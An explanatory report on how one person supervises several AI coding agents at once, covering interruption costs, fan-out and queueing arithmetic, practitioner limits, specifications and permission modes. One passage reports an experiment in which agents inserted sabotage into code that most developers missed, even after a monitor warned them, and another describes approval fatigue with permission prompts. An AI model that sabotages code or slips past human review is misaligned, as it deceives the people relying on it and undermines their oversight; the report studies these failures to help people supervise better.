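# Managing notifications and attention when supervising many AI agents in parallel

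## What supervising several agents involves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. It reads files, runs commands, examines the output and takes the next action until it finishes or something stops it. One person, the supervisor, can run several agents at once. The supervisor writes the instructions, answers the agents' questions and judges the results. Each running agent, with its own task, conversation and workspace, is called an agent session.

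Agents need attention at unpredictable times. One may finish after four minutes, another may need a decision after twenty, and sometimes one hangs without any sign of trouble. Meanwhile, the supervisor has other work, which often requires concentration. Managing notifications and attention means keeping agents from sitting idle while they wait for an answer, without making the supervisor switch between windows all day. Engineers faced a related problem with autopilots and industrial robots long before language models, and they call the study of it human supervisory control.

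### What happens in a session

A coding session starts from a written instruction, for example to fix a bug. The agent searches the code, edits files, runs the tests and repairs what fails. It usually delivers a branch, a separate line of changes that the supervisor reads before merging into the project. A research session delivers an answer or a recommendation. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of asking an agent whether two software libraries work together. The agent builds a small prototype to find out, and nobody needs to keep the code. Researchers at AI companies delegate larger pieces of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff use agents, often in concurrent sessions, to write research code, solve technical problems and watch over experiments.

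A local session runs on the supervisor's own computer and uses the files, tools and settings already there. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a local session in the background keeps running after the supervisor closes the terminal window. It resumes when the computer wakes from sleep, but shutting the computer down stops it. A cloud session runs on a remote virtual machine. According to Anthropic, the virtual machine first copies the project's code and runs a setup script, and the service then sets what the agent can reach on the internet. The agent then works, tests and pushes a branch for review. The supervisor can close the browser tab and pick up the result later on a phone.

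Cloud sessions suit parallel work because each task gets its own machine and branch, so two agents cannot overwrite each other's files while they work. The supervisor also isn't asked to approve individual actions, because Anthropic's cloud sessions do not offer that option. Instead, an automatic classifier reviews the actions, the agent edits without stopping, or the agent proposes a whole plan and waits for approval. Work that depends on local tools still belongs on the local machine, and many people use both local and cloud sessions.

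People usually start a second session because the first leaves them with nothing to do. They can hardly read as fast as an agent writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on tasks of about 40 minutes and found that they did not watch the agents continuously. Participants distinguished monitoring, when they read along, from waiting, when they left the agent alone. One used the wait to plan and launch the next task, while another did other work or watched YouTube.

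### An hour with three sessions

Ines, a hypothetical developer, has a design document to write by noon. At 9:00 she starts a local session to fix a bug in a search page. At 9:05, while that agent reads the code, she starts a cloud session to write tests for the payment module. At 9:09 she starts a local research session to compare three libraries that export PDF files. Then she opens the design document.

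At 9:15 the search agent needs Ines's approval before it can delete an old index file. This is a *permission request*. She sees the banner, reads the command, approves it and is back at her document within a minute, though she takes a while longer to regain her train of thought.

At 9:22 the library agent asks whether the project may use a library with a paid licence. The banner appears while Ines is mid-sentence, and she does not take it in.

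At 9:30 the cloud agent pushes a branch with fourteen new tests, all passing. This is a *completion*. Ines sees it and leaves it for later.

At 9:41 Ines finishes a paragraph and checks her agents' windows. One agent has waited nineteen minutes for an answer to the licence question, which she gives in five seconds. She sees that the search agent has been running the project's test suite since 9:24, though the suite normally takes three minutes. The tests need a database that nobody has started, and this *unexpected delay* produced no message. Ines starts the database, and the agent continues.

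At 9:48 the library session ends with an *error* because the disk is full. She deletes old files, restarts the session, and at 9:52 finally opens the branch with the payment tests. Four of the fourteen tests check only that a function returns something, not that it returns the right amount, so she sends the agent a correction. By 10:00 the document has grown by two paragraphs.

An event is a change of this sort, one that may concern the supervisor. The five kinds are completion, question, permission request, error and unexpected delay, and they affect the agent differently. Between 9:22 and 9:41 the library agent was *blocked*: it could not continue until a person answered. The search agent was *stalled*: it appeared to be running but made no progress. Software can report a block easily because the agent has posted a question and stopped, but a stall is harder to detect because the agent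 still seems to be working. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* is the manual for a screen that lists all of a person's background sessions. It gives six states: working, needs input, idle, completed, failed and stopped, which means that somebody or something ended the session. None of these describes a stall, and since "working" covers any session that is running a tool, a hung test run would presumably still count as working. While the screen is open, it also sends a notification when a session needs input, finishes or fails, but the manual lists none for a session that is taking too long.

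### What the interruptions cost Ines

The *interruption cost* is the time, errors and strain that result from breaking off one task to attend to another. Psychologists have measured parts of it for decades. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides an interruption into stages. After an alert arrives, there is a short gap, the *interruption lag*, before the person turns to the new task. After the new task ends, there is another gap, the *resumption lag*, before the person gets going again on the old one. For Ines at 9:16, the resumption lag ran from when she approved the deletion to when she wrote her next useful sentence, so the one-minute approval interrupted her work for more than a minute.

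The lag exists because an intention fades from memory while it is out of use. In the model that Trafton and colleagues use, the strength of a remembered goal is ln(n/√T), where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since it was formed. During an interruption, T grows but n does not. Rehearsing the next step for a few seconds before switching raises n, which should make it easier to resume. Trafton and colleagues tested this on 17 employees of a US naval laboratory. Those who got eight seconds' warning of an interruption resumed faster than those who got none, although the unwarned group improved with practice.

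Besides slowing people down, interruptions often made them forget to return to the task at all, and they made more errors when they did return, according to earlier research summarised in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2023). Most of this work used laboratory tasks with steps that last seconds, so it shows that these effects exist but not how large they are for a programmer who leaves a design document for ten minutes.

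A supervisor who ignores the agents avoids interruptions but loses *situation awareness*, a term used in aviation and other control work for knowing what is happening, what it means and what comes next. At 9:35 Ines had little of it. She did not know that the library agent had a question. She could have seen that the search agent was still running tests, but she had not realized that eleven minutes was too long. She also had not foreseen that three sessions would need her between 9:41 and 10:00. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* says that supervisors without a proper overview usually rely on a set of terminal tabs and "an overloaded mental ledger".

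### What fourteen developers described

Ines's hour is invented, but its events match accounts that Long and colleagues collected in June 2026. They interviewed 14 developers who regularly run parallel sessions, for an hour each, and most participants shared their screens and walked through a real project. On average, participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time on parallel sessions, 49% on a single session and 6% coding without AI. Eight of the fourteen reported running three sessions at once, the most common arrangement. Each participant's maximum was generally between three and eight, though one had a cloud workflow that spread small, isolated issues over 20 sessions.

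Waiting for a build, a test run or an agent to finish consistently led participants to open another session. They then spent the wait supervising. One participant, running five or six things at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. All fourteen participants reported that coordinating and monitoring the work was a burden.

Four signals most often led participants to step in: a completion, a request for clarification, an error, and an unexpected delay, such as a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes and was still running after ten. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but participants missed them most consistently. They found out by accident, when they came across a session that had been stuck for some time. One called this "wasting my agent's time". These are recollections, and Long and colleagues did not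 count how many questions went unseen or for how long. The pattern is still plausible, because the only sign of a missed question is a window with no activity.

From the interviews Long and colleagues drew five practices, which they abbreviate as PILOT.

- **Planning.** Participants cut the work into pieces before opening sessions, prepared instructions and background material, and often chose one main task to follow closely and others to check later.
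- **Isolating.** Eleven of the fourteen split tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. One who had misjudged this found that reconciling the overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
- **Logging.** Seven kept text files of decisions and outcomes, for themselves and as background for the next session. Without such notes, one participant could not remember what he or she had told the agent in another window.
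- **Observing.** Ten arranged their screens so that a single glance reached every session. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. In both arrangements, turning away even briefly often meant missing an update.
- **Triaging.** Participants worked out which session needed them now, mostly from improvised cues such as a spinner that had stopped turning.

The choice of participants affects how far these findings generalise. Long and colleagues work at Microsoft Research and recruited all fourteen participants through an internal mailing list of their own research organisation. Seven were doctoral interns. The invitation asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so it is unsurprising that three was typical, and this number is little evidence about developers in general. The findings about the kinds of event and the ways of missing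 them depend less on who took part.

### Noticing, deciding and verifying

Three different limits on supervision can leave agents idle or let bad work go unnoticed, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. People tend to describe all three as the supervisor having too many agents to keep track of.

*Noticing* is finding out that an event has happened. Ines failed to notice one at 9:22, and a more persistent alert might have saved nineteen minutes. Better displays and notifications address this limit.

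*Deciding* is choosing what to do about the event: answer, redirect the agent, stop it, or let it wait. The licence question took five seconds because Ines knew the answer. If the agent had asked which of two database designs to follow, she would first have had to recall what the task was for and what the agent had already tried. An earlier alert would only have made her face that difficulty sooner. Context helps, as does leaving fewer decisions open when the agent starts. People still need to make decisions as agents improve at longer work. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

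*Verifying* means establishing whether the work is right. The payment branch had passed every test, and Ines had seen at once that it was finished and sensibly decided to review it later. She still didn't know that four of the tests were nearly worthless. This is why Park and colleagues treat review as a separate stage from monitoring. Their participants read the changes, ran tests and tried the new feature, often several times, and one explained that gaps between intention and result only become visible during review.

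Verification is also slow, and alerts cannot speed it up. Willison can review and merge only one significant change at a time, so he mostly adds parallel tasks that need little review: research, small maintenance jobs, and code he has specified in detail. *New trend* quotes Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, who has cut back on parallel agents because "it's only so much my mind can review!"

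Developers who notice a warning don't always verify the code. The strongest evidence is an experiment cited by Long and colleagues, in which over 100 developers worked with agents that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said afterwards that they had not dwelt on the alerts. Long and colleagues found a milder problem of this kind when they tested their own tool on 16 developers, who noticed events far more reliably with it but did not feel significantly more in control of the agents.

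## How many agents one person can supervise

With three sessions running, Ines had enough time left in her hour for two paragraphs. How many sessions she could have run depends mainly on how long an agent works before it needs her and how long she then spends on it. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers combined these two durations in a formula to estimate how many robots one operator could direct.

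### Fan-out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines *neglect time* as the time a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to restore the robot to its best performance. For a coding agent, the threshold is usually simple because the agent is either working or has stopped. Interaction time includes everything the supervisor does to get the agent working again, such as reading its question, recalling the task, deciding and typing. If the agent stopped because it had finished, interaction time also includes judging the result and writing the next assignment.

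Suppose that each of Ines's agents works for 20 minutes and then needs her for 4. One agent takes up 4 of every 24 minutes, or a sixth of her attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this fraction the attention demand. They define *fan-out*, the number of agents that one person can keep usefully busy, as its inverse:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

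For Ines, that is 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. While the first agent works for 20 minutes, she has time for five 4-minute interactions with other agents. If she starts at 9:00, she instructs the first agent until 9:04, the second until 9:08, and so on until she finishes with the sixth at 9:24, when the first agent completes its 20 minutes of work. No agent has to wait for her, but she has no time left for her design document.

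A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator gains nothing. Similarly, a detailed specification that doubles the neglect time to 40 minutes but also doubles the interaction time to 8 leaves the fan-out at six. They also point out that a robot has a longer neglect time if it moves more slowly. An agent that took 40 minutes to reach the same question would raise Ines's fan-out to eleven, but she would get no more work out of the hour.

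In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood measured how many simulated robots one person could keep moving during a maze search. They gave each of eight participants 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and had them race for prize money because earlier volunteers had not tried very hard. All the robots had the same controls but differed in intelligence. Participants kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots simply stopped at obstacles, 2.9 when they bounced off them, and 5.1 when they planned a path. With planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. It fell to 4.0 in the original maze when participants used a smaller screen and had to scroll. The robot, the task and the interface all affected the result, so a person's limit can only be stated for a given combination of the three.

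Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The times they measured were much longer than people left the robot alone in practice, because people saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robot and set it nearer goals. Similarly, if an agent can work alone for 20 minutes but Ines doesn't trust it and checks on it after ten, its neglect time is ten minutes.

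They therefore switched to *activity time*, the time a robot keeps making progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time. The two versions of fan-out can differ by one, depending on whether the machine works during the interaction. A car moves while its driver steers, but a coding agent is usually idle while the supervisor reads and types. In the timetable above, Ines has six agents, and at any moment five are working while she attends to the other one.

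The formula also assumes that the agents are alike and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to interact with all the others. Suppose Ines has two of her usual agents and a third that needs her every 5 minutes. The first two can take up 8 minutes together, so the third would sometimes sit idle for 3 minutes. She may do better to make such an agent the one task she follows closely and keep the others in the background.

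### Waits that the formula leaves out

Real agents do not keep to a timetable. Two of them may need Ines at once, or one may need her without her knowing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the formula as *wait time*:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If Ines's agents wait 6 minutes on average before she turns to them, her fan-out falls from 6 to 20/(4 + 6) + 1 = 3.

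Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with twelve participants, most of them military personnel or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. The mean wait in the queue was 35 seconds. The mean wait when a drone needed attention and the operator did not realise it was 264 seconds. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. (The totals also included the time drones waited while an operator was working on their problem, which the formula counts as interaction.)

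Under the heavier workload, the added delays lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The 36% drop was with the most automated version, which announced each weapon action and carried it out unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Even with that version, operators overlooked drones that needed a new plan. Another version, which predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, did badly because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

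Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little. Cummings and Mitchell describe the formula as an upper limit and warn against applying specific results to other fields. The finding that a large share of waits went unnoticed is more likely to apply elsewhere, since developers interviewed by Long and colleagues also missed questions and found them later by accident.

### The supervisor as a queue

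Calculating how much of the delay comes from several agents needing Ines at once doesn't require an experiment. Engineers use the same calculation for a mechanic who looks after a fixed number of machines that break down at random.

In the calculation, both durations are random and exponentially distributed, with averages of 20 and 4 minutes. Many are short, a few are very long, and the time already elapsed doesn't help predict how much remains. Ines notices each request immediately and answers requests one at a time in order of arrival, starting each as soon as she is free.

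The ratio of interaction time to neglect time is 4/20 = 0.2. With three agents, the relative likelihoods that none, one, two or three need her are:

- none: 1
- one: 3 × 0.2 = 0.6
- two: 3 × 2 × 0.2² = 0.24
- three: 3 × 2 × 1 × 0.2³ = 0.048

These add up to 1.888, so Ines is free for 1/1.888 = 53% of the time and busy for 47%. If she were always busy, she would answer 15 requests an hour, so she actually answers 47% of that, or 7.1. Each agent therefore gets an answer about 2.35 times an hour, or every 25.5 minutes. It works for 20 of those minutes, spends 4 with Ines, and waits 1.5 for her to begin.

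For six agents the likelihoods add up to 5.21, and for ten to 54.4. The same steps give:

| Agents | Requests answered per hour | Average wait before an answer begins | Agents working, on average | Ines's free minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.5 min | 2.4 | 32 |
| 6 | 12.1 | 5.7 min | 4.0 | 11 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 16.7 min | 4.9 | 1 |

With six agents on a perfect timetable, Ines would answer 15 requests an hour and no agent would wait. Just making the arrivals random reduces that to 12 an hour and creates a wait of nearly 6 minutes. She still has 11 free minutes an hour, but they fall when no agent needs her. Going from six agents to ten increases the average number working at once by less than one, triples the wait, and leaves her almost no time for other work.

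Now add one minute to each interaction for closing one train of thought and picking up another. (A later section, "Deciding when to interrupt", deals with what switching really costs.) Interaction time becomes 5 minutes, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 5, and the ratio in the calculation rises to 0.25:

| Agents | Requests answered per hour | Average wait before an answer begins | Agents working, on average | Ines's free minutes per hour |
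|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6 | 2.3 min | 2.2 | 27 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 9.0 min | 3.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 25.3 min | 4.0 | less than 1 |

The extra minute spent switching adds over 3 minutes to the wait with six agents and over 8 with ten, because each agent also waits through the extra minutes for the agents ahead of it. Ten agents with the extra minute get slightly fewer answers than six without it.

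The time each interaction takes probably grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide this time into choosing which robot to attend to, recovering its context, solving its problem and giving the command. They expected the first two to take longer with more robots, and their results fit this expectation. When they made the bouncing robots faster, so that participants could keep fewer of them going, the effort per interaction fell from 3.5 to 2.5 on their scale.

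Each minute that a request goes unnoticed slows Ines down less than an extra minute of her attention would. If requests from six agents go unseen for 5 minutes on average, she answers 10.8 an hour, close to the 10.6 she answers with one extra minute of switching. The agents are idle while their requests go unseen, but Ines can use that time for something else.

Neither table shows a point where adding agents suddenly stops working, so where to stop is partly a choice. Two rough checks suggest four agents for Ines. According to research that Cummings and Mitchell cite, operators do markedly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents keep Ines busy 60% of the time, or 69% with the switching minute included, and a fifth takes her over 70% either way. The second check puts the calculated wait back into the corrected formula. Four agents wait 2.6 minutes on average, and 20/(4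 + 2.6) + 1 is almost exactly 4. With five agents, the wait is 4 minutes and the formula gives only 3.5 agents.

The corrected formula gives a conservative estimate, though, because it counts an agent's time in the queue as part of Ines's interaction time, even though she is helping another agent then. She could run more than four agents and get more done if she accepted longer waits and a broken-up day. If the design document matters most, she should run fewer than four.

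### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Ines's figures are invented. The best source for a sense of real figures at a company that relies on agents is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues that Anthropic published about itself in October 2026. It concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. The evidence is mostly usage records and automatic classification, with 17 employee interviews for context.

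In August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research organisation and explains the method. Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that employees had started themselves, and added the hours of any subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of its task. They included time the model spent generating text or using tools, and left out waits longer than 30 minutes. They calculated employees' hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

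The ratio does not mean that each person supervised six agents at once. One session with five subagents can add six agent hours in an hour while giving the person only one conversation to answer. Agents can also run overnight. If employees worked more than 40 hours a week, the true ratio was lower.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. That looks like direct evidence of overloaded supervisors, but at least three situations in Ines's terms would produce it:

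- She has 25 agents with the usual 20 and 4 minutes. Each gets her attention once in 100 minutes and works for 20 of them. Here she really is the bottleneck.
- She has one agent, which works for a minute and then waits 4 minutes while she reads and replies. There is no queue at all.
- She has three agents and goes to meetings or simply doesn't notice them, so that each waits 76 minutes at a time. Queueing would explain only a minute or two of that.

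An average over all sessions cannot distinguish between these, and they need different remedies. The third is quite possible at Anthropic, where the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results for one week of output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week, so people cannot supervise engineering agents by reading everything. It corresponds to more than six million words per person, much of it presumably code and intermediate steps that no one needs to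 read in full. The estimate gives little indication of how much reading would be enough, and careful code review is slower than 250 words a minute.

The share of "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Wilmers and colleagues define this as work on the agents themselves: writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards and documenting working methods. The share was 29% in infrastructure. An automatic classifier labelled a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so the percentages describe what people used their sessions for and may differ from the share of working hours.

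Meta-work can make interactions shorter or less frequent, but it also takes attention. If Ines spent 22% of each hour on it, she would have about 47 minutes left, enough for fewer than 12 four-minute interactions instead of 15. To fit in 15 again, she would have to cut the average interaction to about 3 minutes.

Output rose, with engineers making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per person as in December 2025. In one comparison, 192 engineers who had adopted agents added much more code than 74 who had not, and colleagues deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, which Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and the company tripled in size within a year. Anthropic also sells the agents and has released only aggregate figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

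### Does it matter whether agents wait?

Hochstein accepts that people are the bottleneck, but notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for an answer mostly takes up a window on the screen, rather than tying up money as an idle factory machine does.

The queue calculation supports his point. With one agent, Ines would keep it working 83% of the time and answer 2.5 requests an hour. With ten, each would work only 49% of the time, but she would answer 14.7. Running a single agent would therefore keep it busiest but get the least done. Above ten, idle time keeps growing while output hardly changes. With 25 agents, each would wait 80% of the time, and Ines would answer 15 requests an hour. So 80% waiting time does not by itself show that a company is losing anything.

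Waiting does delay individual tasks. A task that needs three answers from Ines spends about 5 minutes in the queue when she runs three agents, 17 when she runs six and 50 when she runs ten. A 50-minute delay is harmless for an overnight clean-up of old code, but for a fix that customers or colleagues are waiting for, it may be worse than running a few fewer agents. Faster alerts won't produce more answers if Ines is busy with other requests, but if she is free and hasn't noticed that an agent is waiting, an alert recovers the time with almost no downside.

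Agent utilisation is therefore a poor target. More useful measures are the number of results that pass review, the delay on urgent tasks and the time the supervisor has left for other work. The calculation covers the last two but not the first, because it counts a careless answer the same as a careful one.

### Practitioners' limits

Developers who write about their own limits say they can supervise between two and a dozen agents, and one company has aimed for a hundred. Much of the disagreement comes from different values in the formula.

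Addy Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, advises developers to match the number of agents to the rate at which they can properly review code. For most people, he puts that number in the low single digits. He compares the supervisor to a lock that only one program thread can hold at a time, because all work that needs real judgement has to pass through one person. Starting more agents only lengthens the queue. His remedy is *backpressure*, an engineering term for slowing the producer to the speed of the consumer.

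Osmani's rule counts all verification as interaction time. In an earlier post, *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) set his own ceiling at three to four threads. He described a typical plan of a two-hour session with three threads, each producing something he can review in 30 minutes. If the reviews fall within the two hours, each thread takes a quarter of his attention, which gives a fan-out of four. He recommends starting with one agent fewer than feels right and watching for when confidence in the accepted work drops. He would try giving each agent a narrower task before removing one.

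In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Rémy Duthu (2026) reports that he capped himself at two agents in March 2026 because each needed constant clarification and approval. Eleven weeks later he ran up to a dozen. By then his agents could take a whole task from a stated goal to finished code, which lengthened their neglect time. He also had a status view that showed which session was waiting, so requests went unnoticed for less time.

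He reports that more than two sessions almost never need him within the same five minutes, and attributes this to independent tasks rarely finishing together. Independence can't be the whole explanation, because if Ines ran a dozen independent agents with her 20-minute neglect time and 4-minute interactions, about seven would need her at any moment. With 4-minute interactions, the neglect time would have to be around two hours for more than two of the twelve to need attention only 4% of the time. The long unattended runs account for most of the change.

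For a two-hour run that takes 4 minutes of a person's time, the formula gives a fan-out of 31, but the 4 minutes leave out most of the review. Duthu says that review got worse and that he reduced his own effort "partly by making my teammates' review more expensive". If each run ended with 20 minutes of human review and one person had to do all of it, the fan-out would be 120/(4 + 20) + 1 = 6. He also wonders whether all of the roughly thirty small chores he cleared in three weeks deserved a reviewer's time, since some may have been low on the list for good reason.

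Superset, which makes software for running coding agents in parallel, reports in *managing coding agents in parallel* that its developers could each reliably manage five to seven agents. The goal was 100 each by the end of 2026. Most of their agents spent longer waiting for review than working, as the queue calculation predicts when interactions are long. Superset gives 15 minutes as an example of the time spent just catching up on half-finished work. With 15-minute interactions and 20 minutes of neglect time, six agents would each wait about 55 minutes.

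Superset wants to lengthen neglect time and shorten interaction time. Agents would work longer and have other agents check the result before a person sees it (see the next section). When an agent does need the supervisor, it would prepare a summary, a running preview and a question that can be answered with yes, no or a choice of options. Tasks would also start automatically, for instance when a build fails, so that nobody has to write out a hundred assignments.

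| Who | Agents at once | What changes in the formula | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osmani | 3 to 4 | Interaction time includes full review | His own rate of review |
| Duthu, March 2026 | 2 | Neglect time is short | Constant questions and approvals |
| Duthu, June 2026 | up to 12 | Neglect time is longer and unnoticed waits are shorter | Review, partly by colleagues |
| Superset, at the time of writing | 5 to 7 | Interaction time is long | Review and switching |
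| Superset, goal | 100 | Neglect time is much longer and interaction time much shorter | How far agents can check each other's work |

For a fan-out of 100, neglect time has to be 99 times interaction time. With Ines's 4-minute interactions, each agent would have to work alone for more than six and a half hours. With her 20-minute runs, she would have 12 seconds per interaction. Two-hour runs would allow 73 seconds, but some agents would still have to wait if requests arrived at random times. In 73 seconds a supervisor can choose between two options or approve a small fix, but can't read a substantial change. Supervising 100 agents therefore depends on handing most verification to other agents. Duthu already has agents review each change before a colleague does, but he says he cannot yet prove that they catch what a careful human would.

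## Reducing the questions that agents bring to the supervisor

A supervisor can lengthen an agent's neglect time by removing its reasons to stop. In a 2026 study of millions of interactions, Anthropic examined why Claude Code paused to ask its users something. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists five reasons, which together account for 92% of the pauses:

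| Why Claude Code paused | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Decide before launch, or let the agent assume |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Give the agent access to logs and tests |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Write a fuller instruction |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Supply them before launch |
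| To get approval before acting | 11% | State in advance what the agent may do |

Anthropic measured only the reasons for the pauses, and the remedies are inferences from those reasons. The model chose to make these pauses. Permission prompts, which the surrounding software raises before certain commands, are presumably additional.

### Decisions before launch

A short instruction leaves many decisions open. If Ines asks for a page that lists customers, somebody has to decide what it shows when the list is empty, what happens to a blocked customer and who may see each field. The programmer Adam Tornhill discusses this problem in *Scaling Agentic Coding As If People Still Mattered* (October 2026) and roughly estimates that five parallel agents give their supervisor about 50 tasks. Martinelli (2026), in *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions*, adds that an agent facing an open decision can only ask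 or guess. Asking stops the agent at an unpredictable moment, while guessing leaves the decision hidden in the code, where the supervisor may not discover it until the software is in use.

Martinelli therefore makes most decisions before the agent starts and records each kind in a fixed place. A use-case specification describes the normal course of a task, its exceptions and the business rules, so the empty list and the blocked customer belong there. A data model fixes the type and length of each field. Architecture decision records hold technical choices, so that agents do not make them again in every task. Questions that nobody can answer yet go into a log for a person to answer later. Developers call this general approach spec-driven development, which Böckeler (2025) describes in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* as writing a specification before writing code with AI.

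Smaller jobs need less. Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, recommends a brief with a handful of headings. At 9:05 Ines told her cloud agent only to write tests for the payment module. Under Osmani's headings she could have written:

- Outcome: tests cover every function that calculates a charge.
- Context: follow the style of the existing invoice tests.
- Constraints: add no new libraries.
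- Non-goals: do not tidy up the payment code itself.
- Off-limits files: everything outside the payment test folder.
- Acceptance criteria: each test compares the exact amount, and at least one test fails if someone changes a price calculation.
- Verification: run the whole payment suite and include its output.

The acceptance criteria would have ruled out the four nearly worthless tests. The limit on files also keeps this agent away from code that another session may be editing. For the library comparison, the words "free licences only" would have prevented a nineteen-minute wait.

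Rules that apply to every task can go into a file that agents read at the start of each session, often named AGENTS.md. Osmani also suggests telling agents to stop and report if they have made no significant progress in 15 minutes. A stalled agent then becomes a blocked one, which produces an alert. The search agent could not have followed this instruction if it could do nothing until its test command returned, so a time limit on the command itself is safer.

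If each question takes Ines 4 minutes to answer plus 1 for switching, a brief that takes 12 minutes to write saves her time once it prevents three questions. If it prevents only two, she loses two minutes, but she can write it when it suits her and no agent has to wait for an answer. This calculation leaves out wrong guesses, which can take up far more time than questions.

Andrea Laforgia objects that when people approve a specification before anyone builds or tests the software, they discover wrong assumptions too late. Martinelli (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development is not Waterfall in a Hoodie*, concedes much of this, agreeing that people skim large batches instead of reviewing them and that an agent can build a lot of code on a bad requirement before anyone notices. He proposes specifying and building in small batches. Martinelli sells training in spec-driven development and supports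 his case with argument and experience, not measurements. Still, small batches limit the damage whichever of them is right, because Ines sees working software before she has specified much more. Where she cannot know the answer in advance, she will learn more from a throwaway prototype than from another page of specification.

Some work will need the supervisor's judgement however well she prepares it. Osmani fully delegates routine jobs with a clear specification, sets checkpoints for shared interfaces and data migrations, and keeps architecture and product decisions for himself. Tornhill runs several agents but allows himself only one *focus task* that needs his judgement and sign-off, and checks on the other agents during breaks. For background work, Martinelli suggests upgrading dependencies, searching for gaps in specifications and making small, fully specified fixes.

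### Permission rules and approval habits

A permission rule settles in advance whether an agent may take a certain kind of action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the options in Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent can read the project's files but needs the supervisor's approval for most edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. A mode for unattended scripts refuses any action that would otherwise need the supervisor's approval. Bypass mode runs nearly everything without approval, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. In any mode, the supervisor can add rules that block particular actions or always require approval for them.

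Ines can sort actions by the damage they could do. Her agents may edit files and run tests in their own branches without asking, because she can throw a branch away. They need her approval to install a library or delete anything outside their workspace. They may never change the live payment database. She did not need to see the search agent's 9:15 request to delete its index file if the agent can rebuild it in a minute.

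Prompts for harmless actions waste time and can make people less careful about what they approve. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and warned of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post on data that Anthropic released that month.

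Someone who reads every command will still approve 97 of 100 if 97 are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of it. Willison explains that partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

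The testers worked in isolated environments, where a bad command could do no real harm, so people may read more carefully on their own machines. Low stakes don't explain the decline within a session as easily, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster. The classifier's 89% doesn't measure how many harmless commands it blocks, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

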